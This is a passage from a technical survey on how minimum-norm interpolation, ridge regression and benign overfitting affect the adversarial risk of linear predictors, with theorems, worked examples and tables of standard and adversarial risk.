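Dividing every input by a number $\eta$ multiplies the minimum-norm coefficients by $\eta$. Predictions and standard risk stay the same, but adversarial risk changes because a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ in the new units has size $\eta\varepsilon$ in the old ones.

Features of variance 1 give an input a typical length of $\sqrt d$, so an attack of fixed length becomes relatively weaker as features are added. Someone who prefers inputs of constant length can divide by $\sqrt d$. The squared norm for $\gamma > 1$ is then

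$$\|\hat w\|_2^2 \approx n\|w^*\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{dn}{d-n} ,$$

where $w^*$ still refers to the original units. As $d$ grows, this no longer vanishes. It approaches $n(\|w^*\|_2^2 + \sigma^2)$, which increases with the number of training examples.

More data can make the minimum-norm predictor more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\|w^*\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ and a Euclidean budget equal to a tenth of an input's length, adversarial risk rises from about 7.2 at $n = 100$ to about 34 at $n = 1{,}000$, while standard risk stays at about 2.0.

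The reason is the same as in the earlier sections. After the inputs are divided by $\sqrt{d}$, every direction has variance $1/d$, so the inputs vary little in any direction compared with the attack budget. The true coefficients now have squared length $d\|w^*\|_2^2$, and more data lets the fit recover a larger share of them. Fitting more noisy labels also lengthens the part of the solution that comes from noise.

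Vilucchio and colleagues find a similar dependence on dimension for classifiers, with inputs of constant length. Suppose a classifier's weights have correlation 0.9 with the true weights, and their error has a random direction. By their formula, an attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1, without changing its true score, can flip the prediction on 34% of inputs when $d = 100$, 83% when $d = 1{,}000$ and practically all when $d = 10{,}000$.

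For per-coordinate attacks, dividing the inputs by $\sqrt d$ is worse still, because $\|\hat w\|_1$ then grows like $\sqrt d$ at fixed $n$. Ribeiro and Schön propose $\sqrt{\log d}$ as the natural scale for this attack. The largest of $d$ Gaussian inputs is typically of this order, so dividing by it keeps the largest coordinate roughly constant. From $d = 1{,}000$ to $d = 100{,}000$, $\|\hat w\|_1$ then grows by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 10 when dividing by $\sqrt d$.

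### Many features that each carry a little signal

In the equal-variance model, standard risk is lowest with few features, so one could avoid the problem by not overparameterizing. Ribeiro and Schön therefore examine cases where more features improve accuracy.

The first adapts an example that Tsipras and colleagues used for classification. The label $y$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and each of $d$ features is a noisy copy of it, with mean $y/\sqrt d$ and variance $1/d$ given $y$. The predictor that gives every feature the coefficient $1/\sqrt d$ averages out the noise and has a standard risk of $1/d$. Its Euclidean norm is 1 for every $d$, but the absolute values of its coefficients add up to $\sqrt d$, so its adversarial risk is at least $\varepsilon^2 d$ when each feature can be changed by up to $\varepsilon$.

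Going from 100 to 10,000 features cuts standard risk from 0.01 to 0.0001. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, adversarial risk also falls, from 0.036 to 0.012, if the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean norm. If it limits the change to each coordinate instead, adversarial risk rises from 1.2 to 100, whereas always predicting zero would give a risk of 1. A minimum-norm fit to training data showed a similar pattern in simulations.

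The second case is closer to a real measurement problem. Twenty hidden variables $z$ determine the label, and the $d$ features are noisy readings of them:

$$x = Wz + u, \qquad y = \theta^\top z + \xi .$$

The hidden variables and the reading noise $u$ have variance 1, and the label noise $\xi$ has variance 0.1. The columns of $W$ are perpendicular, with squared length $d/20$, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the features does not change with $d$. Ribeiro and Schön fitted the minimum-norm solution to 200 training examples, used an attack budget of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times.

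Standard risk kept falling as the number of features $d$ grew past the number of examples $n$, dropping well below the lowest value observed for $d < n$. Euclidean adversarial risk also fell, whether the inputs were divided by $\sqrt d$ or $\sqrt{\log d}$. Per-coordinate adversarial risk rose in proportion to $d$ with the $\sqrt d$ scaling but stayed roughly constant with the $\sqrt{\log d}$ scaling.

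One can see why by rewriting the model as an ordinary linear regression of $y$ on $x$. The true coefficients are $w^* = W\theta/(1 + d/20)$, and the label noise has variance

$$\sigma^2 = 0.1 + \frac{\|\theta\|_2^2}{1 + d/20} .$$

The second term is the uncertainty about the hidden variables that remains after seeing $x$. It shrinks as the number of readings grows, so the labels are effectively less noisy. The squared length of $w^*$ also shrinks, roughly like $20\|\theta\|_2^2/d$, because the same signal is spread over more features.

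The limiting formulas reproduce the pattern when $\theta$ has length 1 and the budget is again 0.1. The Euclidean column uses inputs divided by $\sqrt d$.

| $\gamma$ | Standard risk | Euclidean adversarial risk | Per-coordinate risk, inputs divided by $\sqrt d$ | Per-coordinate risk, inputs divided by $\sqrt{\log d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.8 | 193 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 524 | 2.9 |
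| 20 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 987 | 3.0 |

The same formulas give a best standard risk of about 0.50 with fewer features than examples, and a risk of 1.1 for always predicting zero. Unlike in the equal-variance model, adding features here makes the predictor both more accurate and more robust to Euclidean attacks.

The values in the hundreds are due more to the size of the attack than to the predictor. After division by $\sqrt d$, each input coordinate at $\gamma = 10$ has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a budget of 0.1 moves every coordinate by more than three standard deviations. The whole perturbation is about three times as long as the input vector, and this ratio grows with $d$. Ribeiro and Schön note that the worst results come from this mismatch between limiting the attack per coordinate and holding the Euclidean length of the inputs fixed. They add that the same mismatch is present,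 often unnoticed, in influential examples, including the one by Tsipras and colleagues.

Correcting the mismatch stops the growth but does not make the predictor robust. With inputs divided by $\sqrt{\log d}$, the same budget at $\gamma = 10$ moves each input by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, but adversarial risk is still 2.9, compared with 1.1 for predicting zero. Estimation error explains only part of this, since even the true coefficients would have a risk of about 1.6. Combining 2,000 weak readings gives accurate predictions because their independent errors cancel, but an attacker can shift all the readings so that the errors add up.

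## Why ridge can beat interpolation even without label noise

So far ridge regression has helped by limiting the effect of label noise, by removing leftover starting weights, or by reducing true coefficients that are themselves too sensitive. Donhauser and colleagues study a problem with none of these difficulties, and ridge still beats the minimum-norm interpolator under attack. Their inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the labels equal $x^\top w^*$ exactly, and $w^*$ has length 1. With at least as many examples as input dimensions, least squares recovers $w^*$ and ridge can only do worse, so ridge can help only when there are more dimensions than examples ($\gamma > 1$).

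### Attacks that leave the true output unchanged

Against an unrestricted attacker with a large budget, shrinkage could win simply because the true relation is too sensitive, as Scetbon and Dohmatob showed. To rule this out, Donhauser and colleagues allow only perturbations perpendicular to $w^*$:

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \Delta^\top w^* = 0 .$$

Such a perturbation cannot change $x^\top w^*$, so the true coefficients have zero adversarial risk at every budget. Any adversarial risk in a fitted predictor comes from its errors.

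The idea of such consistent attacks comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), and was motivated by image recognition. If people still recognize a slightly altered image, then some classifier is both accurate and robust, so a real classifier's failure can't be explained by the two being incompatible.

### Errors along and across the true coefficients

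Minimum-norm interpolation can give the wrong coefficients even when the labels are exact. In a problem with three features and true coefficients $w^* = (1, 0, 0)$, the training examples might be $(0,0,1)$ with label 0 and $(1,1,0)$ with label 1. The second example only requires the first two coefficients to sum to 1, and the shortest vector that fits both examples is $\hat w_0 = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. This vector gives the second feature a coefficient of 0.5, although that feature has no effect on the true output. An attacker who raises the second feature by $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the prediction by $0.5\varepsilon$ without changing the true output.

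Raghunathan and colleagues used these training inputs to show that extra data with correct labels can increase standard risk. Without the second example, the fit here would be zero in every coordinate. Adding it increases the risk if the second coordinate has more than three times the variance of the first, because the new error is then in the coordinate that varies more. They also prove that when the variances are equal, extra correct data never increases the standard risk of the minimum-norm fit.

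Donhauser and colleagues split $\hat w$ into a part along $w^*$ and a part $\hat w_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Let $p$ be the distance between the first part and $w^*$, and let $q = \|\hat w_\perp\|_2$. Standard risk, without label noise, is $p^2 + q^2$. An attacker confined to directions perpendicular to $w^*$ can move the prediction only through $\hat w_\perp$, by at most $\varepsilon q$, so the Gaussian formula gives

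$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w) = p^2 + (1+\varepsilon^2)\,q^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\, q\,\sqrt{p^2+q^2} .$$

Standard risk weighs the two errors equally, while adversarial risk puts more weight on $q$.

In the three-input example, $p = q = 0.5$ for the interpolator. Ridge multiplies both nonzero coefficients by $s = 1/(1+\mu)$, so $p = 1 - s/2$ and $q = s/2$. Near $s = 1$, a little shrinkage raises $p$ by as much as it lowers $q$, so standard risk hardly changes, but adversarial risk falls immediately. If all three inputs have variance 1 and the budget is 0.4, adversarial risk is 0.766 for the interpolator and 0.728 at $s = 0.75$.

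### The theorem

Ridge removes a share $\mu/(\hat\lambda_i + \mu)$ of the true coefficient in each sample direction. With Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the sample directions are randomly oriented relative to $w^*$. When $n$ and $d$ are large, $p$ is then the average of these shares over all $d$ directions, and $p^2 + q^2$ is the average of their squares. So $q^2$ is the variance of the shares, and the perpendicular error exists because the fit shrinks some directions more than others.

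The interpolator is an extreme case. It removes the whole coefficient in the $d - n$ directions without data and nothing in the other $n$, so

$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}, \qquad q^2 = \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big) .$$

Ridge increases the average share but makes the shares more equal.

The theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives the exact limits, with label noise allowed. It uses a function $m$, the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Here $m(-\mu)$ is simply the limiting average of $1/(\hat\lambda_i + \mu)$ over all $d$ sample directions, including those with $\hat\lambda_i = 0$, and its derivative $m'(-\mu)$ is the average of $1/(\hat\lambda_i+\mu)^2$. As $n$ and $d$ grow with $d/n \to \gamma$, the risk of ridge regression approaches

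$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w_\mu) \to \mathcal R + \varepsilon^2 \mathcal P + \sqrt{\tfrac{8\varepsilon^2}{\pi}\,\mathcal P\,\mathcal R} ,$$

$$\mathcal R = \mu^2 m'(-\mu) + \sigma^2\gamma\big(m(-\mu) - \mu\, m'(-\mu)\big), \qquad \mathcal P = \mathcal R - \mu^2 m(-\mu)^2 .$$

$\mathcal R$ is the standard risk, measured against the true function, and $\mathcal P$ is the limit of $q^2$. The function has a closed form:

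$$m(-\mu) = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\mu)^2 + 4\gamma\mu} - (1-\gamma+\mu)}{2\gamma\mu} .$$

At $\gamma = 2$ and $\mu = 0.3$ it equals 2, so ridge removes an average share of 0.6. Without label noise, the standard risk is 0.529 and $\mathcal P = 0.529 - 0.36 = 0.169$.

The proof's appendix wrongly gives a finite limit for $m(-\mu)$ when $\gamma > 1$. The directions without data make $m(-\mu)$ grow like $(1-1/\gamma)/\mu$ as the penalty goes to zero. This error does not affect the theorem.

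Donhauser and colleagues explain the benefit of ridge for budgets that are "large enough", but the formulas imply that for every $\gamma > 1$ and every positive budget, some positive penalty beats interpolation. This holds because, at $\mu = 0$, the slope of the noiseless standard risk is zero, while $\mathcal P$ falls at a rate of $2/\gamma^2$.

For standard risk, interpolation is the best ridge solution when the labels are exact. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, similarly find that when gradient descent is run on a sequence of regression tasks, training to convergence on each task is best if the tasks share the same true coefficients and the labels have no noise. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) concludes from its error bounds for binary classification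 that more regularization never helps when no labels are flipped. These results do not cover adversarial risk, so they do not contradict the theorem.

### How much ridge gains

At $\gamma = 2$ and a budget of 0.4, the interpolator has a standard risk of 0.500 and an adversarial risk of 0.766. Ridge with $\mu = 0.3$ lowers the adversarial risk by a modest 2.4%, to 0.748, but raises the standard risk by 6%, to 0.529. The best penalty, about 0.2, does only slightly better.

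Donhauser and colleagues report that the best penalty grows with $\gamma$. The theorem gives these values for noiseless labels and the same budget:

| $\gamma$ | Standard risk, interpolator | Adversarial risk, interpolator | Best penalty $\mu$ | Standard risk, best ridge | Adversarial risk, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.543 | 0.03 | 0.338 | 0.537 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.766 | 0.20 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
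| 3 | 0.667 | 0.948 | 1.27 | 0.714 | 0.901 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 1.054 | 7.8 | 0.881 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 1.096 | infinite | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reduction in adversarial risk grows from 1% to 9%, but at $\gamma = 5$ even the best ridge solution is barely better than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1. Once $\gamma$ exceeds $\pi/(2\varepsilon^2)$, about 9.8 here, no finite penalty beats predicting zero.

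The gain also depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker can move the input in any direction, ridge with $\mu = 0.3$ lowers adversarial risk at $\gamma = 2$ from 0.899 to 0.849, because this risk is also lower for a predictor that responds less to real changes in the output. The gain nearly disappears if all test inputs must shift by the same vector, perpendicular to $w^*$ and at most 0.4 long. Donhauser and colleagues point out that adversarial risk is an upper bound on the error under such a shift. The worst shift gives an error of 0.540 for the interpolator, 0.557 for ridge with $\mu = 0.3$, and 0.538 for ridge with the best penalty. Most of the benefit in the theorem depends on the attacker being able to choose a different perturbation for each input.

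Donhauser and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 1,000 training examples and various input dimensions, using either exact labels or labels with noise of variance 0.2. The simulated risks closely matched the theorem's limits, and ridge reduced adversarial risk in both cases, even far beyond $\gamma = 1$. The gain is much larger with label noise than without it. At $\gamma = 2$ with $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the formulas give an adversarial risk of 1.130 for the interpolator and 0.861 for the best ridge penalty, a reduction of 24%.

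For these comparisons they chose the penalty using the exact population risk, and they suggest cross-validation for practice. But ordinary cross-validation would not find the right penalty here, because it estimates standard risk, which is lowest at $\mu = 0$ when the labels are exact. Validating against the restricted attacks would require knowing the direction of $w^*$.

### Directions with no data

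The population in this model has no low-variance directions, but at $\gamma = 2$ the training inputs span only half of the dimensions, and the minimum-norm predictor has zero coefficients in the directions orthogonal to that span.

In earlier sections, a direction without data was dangerous when the fit had a spurious coefficient there. Here the trouble is that the fit has no coefficient where the true relation does. The attacker moves the input along directions the sample covers and compensates along directions it does not, so that the two effects on the true output cancel. The predictor responds only to the first part. In the three-input example, raising the second input is exactly such a combination, since

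$$(0,1,0) = \tfrac12(1,1,0) - \tfrac12(1,-1,0) .$$

The data cover $(1,1,0)$ and say nothing about $(1,-1,0)$.

Ridge can only shrink the coefficients that the data determined; it cannot supply the missing one. This shrinkage makes the predictor respond less to the uncompensated half of the attack. Because new inputs vary along the missed directions, the interpolator's standard risk at $\gamma = 2$ is already half the variance of the true output, and a test set would reveal a poor predictor without any attack.

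Whether ridge helps therefore depends on which of the two errors the test emphasizes. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows the opposite case. It keeps equal-variance training inputs but lets the test inputs have a different covariance, with no attacker. If the test inputs vary sufficiently more along $w^*$ than in an average direction, the best ridge penalty for $\gamma > 1$ is negative, so the coefficient vector should be longer than the minimum-norm solution. The test then puts more weight on $p$, and the negative penalty reduces this error by undoing some of the shrinkage that interpolation already causes.

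### In what sense noiseless interpolation is robust

Hao and Zhang remark that without label noise, the interpolator is "always robust to adversarial attacks". This only seems to contradict Donhauser and colleagues, who study a different question. The noiseless interpolator is a projection of $w^*$, so it is never longer than $w^*$. An unrestricted Euclidean attack therefore can't move its prediction further than it could move the prediction of the true coefficients. At $\gamma = 2$, the interpolator's length is about 0.71, compared with 1 for $w^*$.

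Hao and Zhang study adversarial risk that grows without limit. Label noise can cause such growth, and a projection rules it out. But a bounded risk need not be the lowest possible. Under attacks perpendicular to $w^*$, the true coefficients' prediction does not change, while the interpolator's can still move by $0.5\varepsilon$. Hao and Zhang describe the adversarial effect in Donhauser and colleagues' model as mild, and the numbers above support that description.

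The weakness comes from choosing the shortest of the many vectors that fit, not from interpolation itself. With exact labels, $w^*$ also fits every training example, and it has zero risk of both kinds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* raises a similar objection to both papers, which study one particular interpolator and leave open whether another might be more robust. In this model, however, identifying a better interpolator requires knowledge beyond the data, for example that most true coefficients are zero.

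### Classification

Donhauser and colleagues find that regularization matters more in classification, though the mechanism is different. The label is now the sign of $x^\top w^*$, with $w^* = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, so it depends only on the first input. They fit logistic regression with a ridge penalty, using adversarial training against per-coordinate attacks. A linear classifier can interpolate even perturbed training examples, because it needs only the correct sign on each. As the penalty goes to zero, the fit approaches the classifier with the widest margin on the perturbed examples.

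With 1,000 examples, 8,000 input features and a perturbation budget of 0.1, both standard and adversarial error increased substantially when the penalty was lowered well past the point where the classifier got every perturbed training example right. Running unpenalized gradient descent for longer had the same effect.

Adversarial training can itself introduce label noise. About 8% of examples have a first input within 0.1 of zero, so a perturbation of that size can push them across the true boundary while their labels stay the same. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with perturbations that never cross the boundary. The overfitting remained, and a second theorem confirms it for large $n$ and $d$, although its formulas require solving an optimization problem numerically.

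One proposed explanation is that a wide margin on every example requires many small coefficients. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so raising the smallest margin means adding a little weight for each example. This increases the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which per-coordinate attacks exploit. A stronger ridge penalty makes the fit depend more on the average margin, which a sparse classifier can make large. Simulations agree with this explanation, but it is still a conjecture, and the choice of a sparse $w^*$ favors it.

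In one experiment, flipping a moderate fraction of the training labels surprisingly lowered the adversarial error of the unpenalized classifier. The same explanation applies, because the classifier could no longer separate the perturbed examples and so could not reach the widest-margin solution. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave a lower adversarial error, and Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels.

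Ridge gave almost no benefit in classification against Euclidean attacks, although the regression theorem might suggest the opposite. The regression gain comes from shortening the coefficient vector, and a classifier's decisions do not depend on that vector's length. At $\gamma = 2$, a penalty of 0.3 shortens the vector from 0.71 to 0.57 but barely changes its angle to $w^*$, from 45 to 45.8 degrees. Multiplying the interpolator by 0.75 gives an adversarial risk of 0.728, lower than any ridge penalty achieves.

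### Early stopping on cleaned images

To test whether the effect extends beyond linear models, Donhauser and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten ones from threes. They tried to remove label noise from MNIST by training networks of three widths on the full training set and discarding every image that at least one of them needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images. Accuracy under per-coordinate attacks peaked before the end of training and then dropped noticeably, even for networks with far more parameters than examples.

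This evidence is only suggestive, because discarding hard images should remove most mislabeled ones but may not remove all the noise. The comparison also uses the stopping point with the best accuracy on the attacked test images, so a practitioner who had to choose one in advance would probably gain less.

The result also contrasts with the MNIST experiments of Haldar and colleagues, in which longer training improved accuracy under attack. The two experiments differ in too many ways, including the networks and the choice of images, to show which factor decides whether longer training helps or hurts.

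## Interpolating noisy labels when many directions have low variance

In the equal-variance model, interpolating with many more features than examples gives poor predictions even without an attack, but interpolation can work well with other covariance matrices. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolator fits every noisy label exactly and still predicts almost as well as the true coefficients. This benign overfitting requires a few high-variance directions that carry the signal and a very large number of low-variance directions that absorb the noise.

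### How the noise gets absorbed

In this example, the inputs have one direction of variance 1 and 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001. There are 100 training examples, the label noise has variance 1, and the true coefficient is 1 in the high-variance direction and 0 in the others. The tail of an input is its component in the low-variance directions, and $S$ is the total variance of those directions, here $10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1$.

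Every tail has a squared length of about $S$. Two different tails are nearly perpendicular, since their inner product has mean zero and a standard deviation of only 0.01. If example $j$ has label error $\xi_j$, the predictor can therefore fit that error by adding $\xi_j/S$ times the example's tail to the coefficients. This changes the prediction for example $j$ by about $\xi_j$, and the prediction for any other example by about a hundredth of that.

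A new input's tail is nearly perpendicular to all 100 training tails. Each absorbed error shifts the prediction by about 0.01, up or down at random, so the shifts mostly cancel and leave an error with a variance of about 0.01. An attacker can instead move the input along the weighted sum of the training tails, where all the shifts add up. Hao and Zhang give a similar explanation, in which near-perpendicular tails keep standard risk low but a worst-case perturbation removes that protection.

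### Effective rank

How many low-variance directions are enough? Bartlett and colleagues answer with two versions of effective rank. Let $T_k$ be the total variance of the directions that remain after the first $k$. Then

$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2} .$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, $r_k$ and $R_k$ both equal the number of these directions. Both are smaller if a few of them account for most of the variance, and $R_k$ is never below $r_k$. The tail begins after direction $k^*$, the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. In the example, $r_0 = 2$ and $r_1 = 10{,}000$, so $k^* = 1$.

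Their main theorem concerns inputs whose principal components are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, label noise adds to standard risk an amount within constant factors of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right) .$$

The term $k^*/n$ is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ coefficients by least squares, and $n/R_{k^*}$ is the error from fitting $n$ label errors in the tail. Each is 0.01 in the example, so the standard risk, excluding label noise, is about 0.02. If $k^*$ is not small compared with $n$, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma^2$ to the risk.

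The interpolator must also preserve the signal. Ridge regression adds $n\mu$ to the diagonal of $XX^\top$, and the tails add about $S$, so in the high-variance directions the interpolator behaves like ridge with a penalty of $S/n$. In the example this implicit penalty is 0.01, so the interpolator keeps 99% of the true coefficient, and the shrinkage adds only 0.0001 to the standard risk.

Tsigler and Bartlett, in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020), extended the analysis to ridge regression and took account of where the signal lies. As Hao and Zhang restate their conditions, with $S = \sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i$, overfitting is benign if

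$$\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i (w^*_i)^2 \to 0, \qquad \Big(\frac{S}{n}\Big)^2 \sum_{i\le k^*}\frac{(w^*_i)^2}{\lambda_i} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0 .$$

In words, the tail holds almost none of the signal, the implicit penalty barely shrinks the rest, and both noise terms vanish.

These conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but growing than when it is infinite. Bartlett and colleagues show that with infinitely many directions and fixed variances of the form $i^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(i+1)$, overfitting is benign only if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta > 1$. In the finite case, suppose we take variances that fall exponentially and add the same small variance to every direction. Overfitting is then benign whenever $d$ is much larger than $n$ and the total added variance is small compared with $n$, but not exponentially small.

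### What interpolation costs in coefficient length

The part of the minimum-norm solution that comes from noise is $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi$, and its expected squared length is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues of $XX^\top$. To find those eigenvalues, write

$$XX^\top = \sum_{i\le k^*}\lambda_i z_i z_i^\top + \sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i z_i z_i^\top ,$$

where $z_i$ lists the $n$ training values of the $i$-th principal component, rescaled to variance 1. The second sum contains the inner products between tails. Its diagonal entries are close to $S$ and its other entries are close to zero, so it is approximately $S$ times the identity matrix. Bartlett and colleagues prove that all its eigenvalues equal $S$ up to a constant factor once $r_{k^*}$ is large enough. In the example, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts them between 0.81 and 1.21.

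The first sum has rank $k^*$, so it substantially raises at most $k^*$ of the $n$ eigenvalues. The others stay near $S$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi\|_2^2 \approx \frac{n\sigma^2}{S} .$$

In the example, $\|\hat w\|_2^2$ is about 100, while the true coefficients have squared length 1. A Euclidean budget of 0.1, about 7% of a typical input's length, adds about 1 to the interpolator's risk through the term $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2$. The interpolator's standard risk is only 0.02, but its adversarial risk against the true function is about 1.26 once the middle term of the Gaussian formula is included. This is worse than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 1. The true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

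The formula closely matches the equal-variance model when $\gamma$ is large. If every direction has variance 1 and the tail includes all of them, then $S = d$ and the formula gives $\sigma^2/\gamma$, while the exact limit is $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, these are 0.10 and 0.11 at $\gamma = 10$. At $\gamma = 2$ they are 0.5 and 1, because the training inputs are no longer close to perpendicular. Dividing the inputs by $\sqrt d$ makes $S = 1$ and the noise part about $n\sigma^2$, which matches the earlier result for inputs of constant length.

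One can also write the noise part as $\sigma^2$ divided by the implicit penalty $S/n$. To preserve the signal, this penalty must be small compared with the variances of the signal directions, but a small penalty makes the noise part large. The same small penalty that makes overfitting benign for average error therefore makes the predictor sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

An attacker can change the prediction by about $\sigma$ by moving an input $\sqrt{S/n}$ in the worst direction. This step is $1/\sqrt n$ of a typical tail's length, or 10% with 100 examples and 0.1% with a million.

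### When adversarial risk grows without limit

Hao and Zhang turn this into a theorem about Euclidean attacks, with errors measured against the true function. Suppose the four conditions for benign overfitting hold and the label noise satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S/n} \to \infty .$$

Then, as $n$ grows, the minimum-norm interpolator's standard risk goes to zero in probability, while its adversarial risk divided by $\varepsilon^2$ goes to infinity.

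The theorem essentially shows that the squared norm is at least a constant times $n\sigma^2/S$, and the noise condition requires this quantity to diverge. The condition is mild because, if the largest variance is bounded and the signal does not fade, benign overfitting implies that $S/n$ goes to zero, so any fixed amount of label noise is enough.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the exact noise term for ridge regression,

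$$\sigma^2 \sum_i \lambda_i\, z_i^\top (XX^\top + n\mu I)^{-2} z_i .$$

Since $z_i$ also appears inside $XX^\top$, Hao and Zhang first use a matrix identity to separate it from the other directions. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and standard bounds on the length of $z_i$ and on the eigenvalues of what remains. Each direction turns out to contribute at least a constant times

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i}\left(1 + \frac{S + n\mu}{n\lambda_i}\right)^{-2} .$$

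In a tail direction the fraction inside the bracket dominates, which leaves $n\sigma^2\lambda_i/(S+n\mu)^2$. Adding these up over the tail gives

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 S}{(S + n\mu)^2} ,$$

and setting $\mu = 0$ recovers $n\sigma^2/S$. No single tail direction needs a large coefficient. In the example each is about 0.1, but there are 10,000 of them.

Choosing a different interpolator would not help against Euclidean attacks, because every other one has at least as large a norm. So when the labels are noisy and $S$ is small compared with $n\sigma^2$, every interpolating linear predictor is fragile, unlike in the noiseless case.

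The theorem does not give a rate for the growth of adversarial risk, and the rate varies widely. With infinitely many directions of variance $1/(i\ln^2(i+1))$, standard risk falls like $1/\ln n$, while the squared norm grows like $n\ln n$. Going from a thousand examples to a million would halve standard risk and raise the squared norm roughly 2,000-fold. At the other extreme, a tail with $S = n/\ln n$ gives a squared norm of about $\sigma^2 \ln n$, or about $14\sigma^2$ at a million examples.

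Hao and Zhang also prove a version for wide two-layer networks whose training is almost linear.

### Ridge regression in the same problem

An explicit ridge penalty adds to the implicit one. The high-variance direction sees a total penalty of $S/n + \mu$, while the noise part of the squared norm falls to $n\sigma^2S/(S+n\mu)^2$. In the example, with a budget of 0.1 and errors measured against the true function, the calculation gives:

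| Penalty $\mu$ | Share of the true coefficient kept | Noise part of the squared norm | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 | 0.020 | 1.26 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 25 | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| 0.09 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

A ridge penalty of 0.09 cuts the noise part of the squared norm by a factor of 100, and adversarial risk by a factor of about 20, without raising standard risk. Standard risk is lowest at a penalty of about 0.025, so ridge makes sense here even if only average error matters. That smaller penalty also lowers adversarial risk to 0.15.

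Ridge does better than a larger tail because it stops interpolating. Raising $S$ from 1 to 10 gives the same total penalty as ridge, 0.1, and so shrinks the true coefficient by the same amount. But the noise part is 10 instead of 1, because the predictor still fits every label error exactly.

These numbers depend on the size of the true coefficient. If it were 10 instead of 1, a penalty of 0.09 would add about 0.83 to standard risk, and a smaller penalty would be better.

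### What the trade-off theorem rules out

The table may look as if it contradicts Hao and Zhang's second theorem, which concerns every ridge penalty. Under further conditions, they prove that for all $\mu > 0$

$$\frac{R(\hat w_\mu)}{\|w^*\|_2^2\, R(\hat w_0)} + \frac{R_\varepsilon(\hat w_\mu)}{\varepsilon^2} \to \infty ,$$

where $R$ leaves out the label noise. Their abstract concludes that no penalty can make standard risk and adversarial risk small at the same time. The theorem is weaker than that. It divides the standard risk of ridge by that of the interpolator, which itself goes to zero. If adversarial risk stays bounded, the theorem implies that the standard risk of ridge must fall more slowly than the interpolator's, but it can still fall to zero.

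The proof treats three ranges of penalty. If $\mu$ is at most $S/n$, the norm diverges almost as it does without a penalty. If $\mu$ is at least the largest variance, ridge loses a fixed share of the signal. Between the two, Hao and Zhang show that over most of the range

$$R(\hat w_\mu)\;\mathbb{E}\|\hat w_\mu\|_2^2 \;\ge\; C\,\sigma^2\|w^*\|_2^2\,\sqrt{\max\Big\{\frac{k^*}{n},\, \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big\}}$$

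for some constant $C$. Under benign overfitting the square root goes to zero, so the inequality is compatible with a bounded norm and a vanishing standard risk.

In one of Hao and Zhang's own examples, a ridge penalty keeps adversarial risk bounded with only a small loss of accuracy. The example has variances $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$, squared true coefficients $1/(i\log^2(i+1))$ and label noise of variance $n^{-1/4}$. The total variance of the tail is about $\sqrt n$, so the noise part of the interpolator's squared norm grows like $n^{1/4}$. With a ridge penalty of $n^{-3/8}$, the noise part stays bounded. Ignoring logarithmic factors, standard risk then falls like $n^{-3/8}$ instead of the interpolator's $n^{-1/2}$. The ratio of the two grows like $n^{1/8}$, as the theorem requires, but it is still less than 6 at a million examples, so the trade seems worthwhile.

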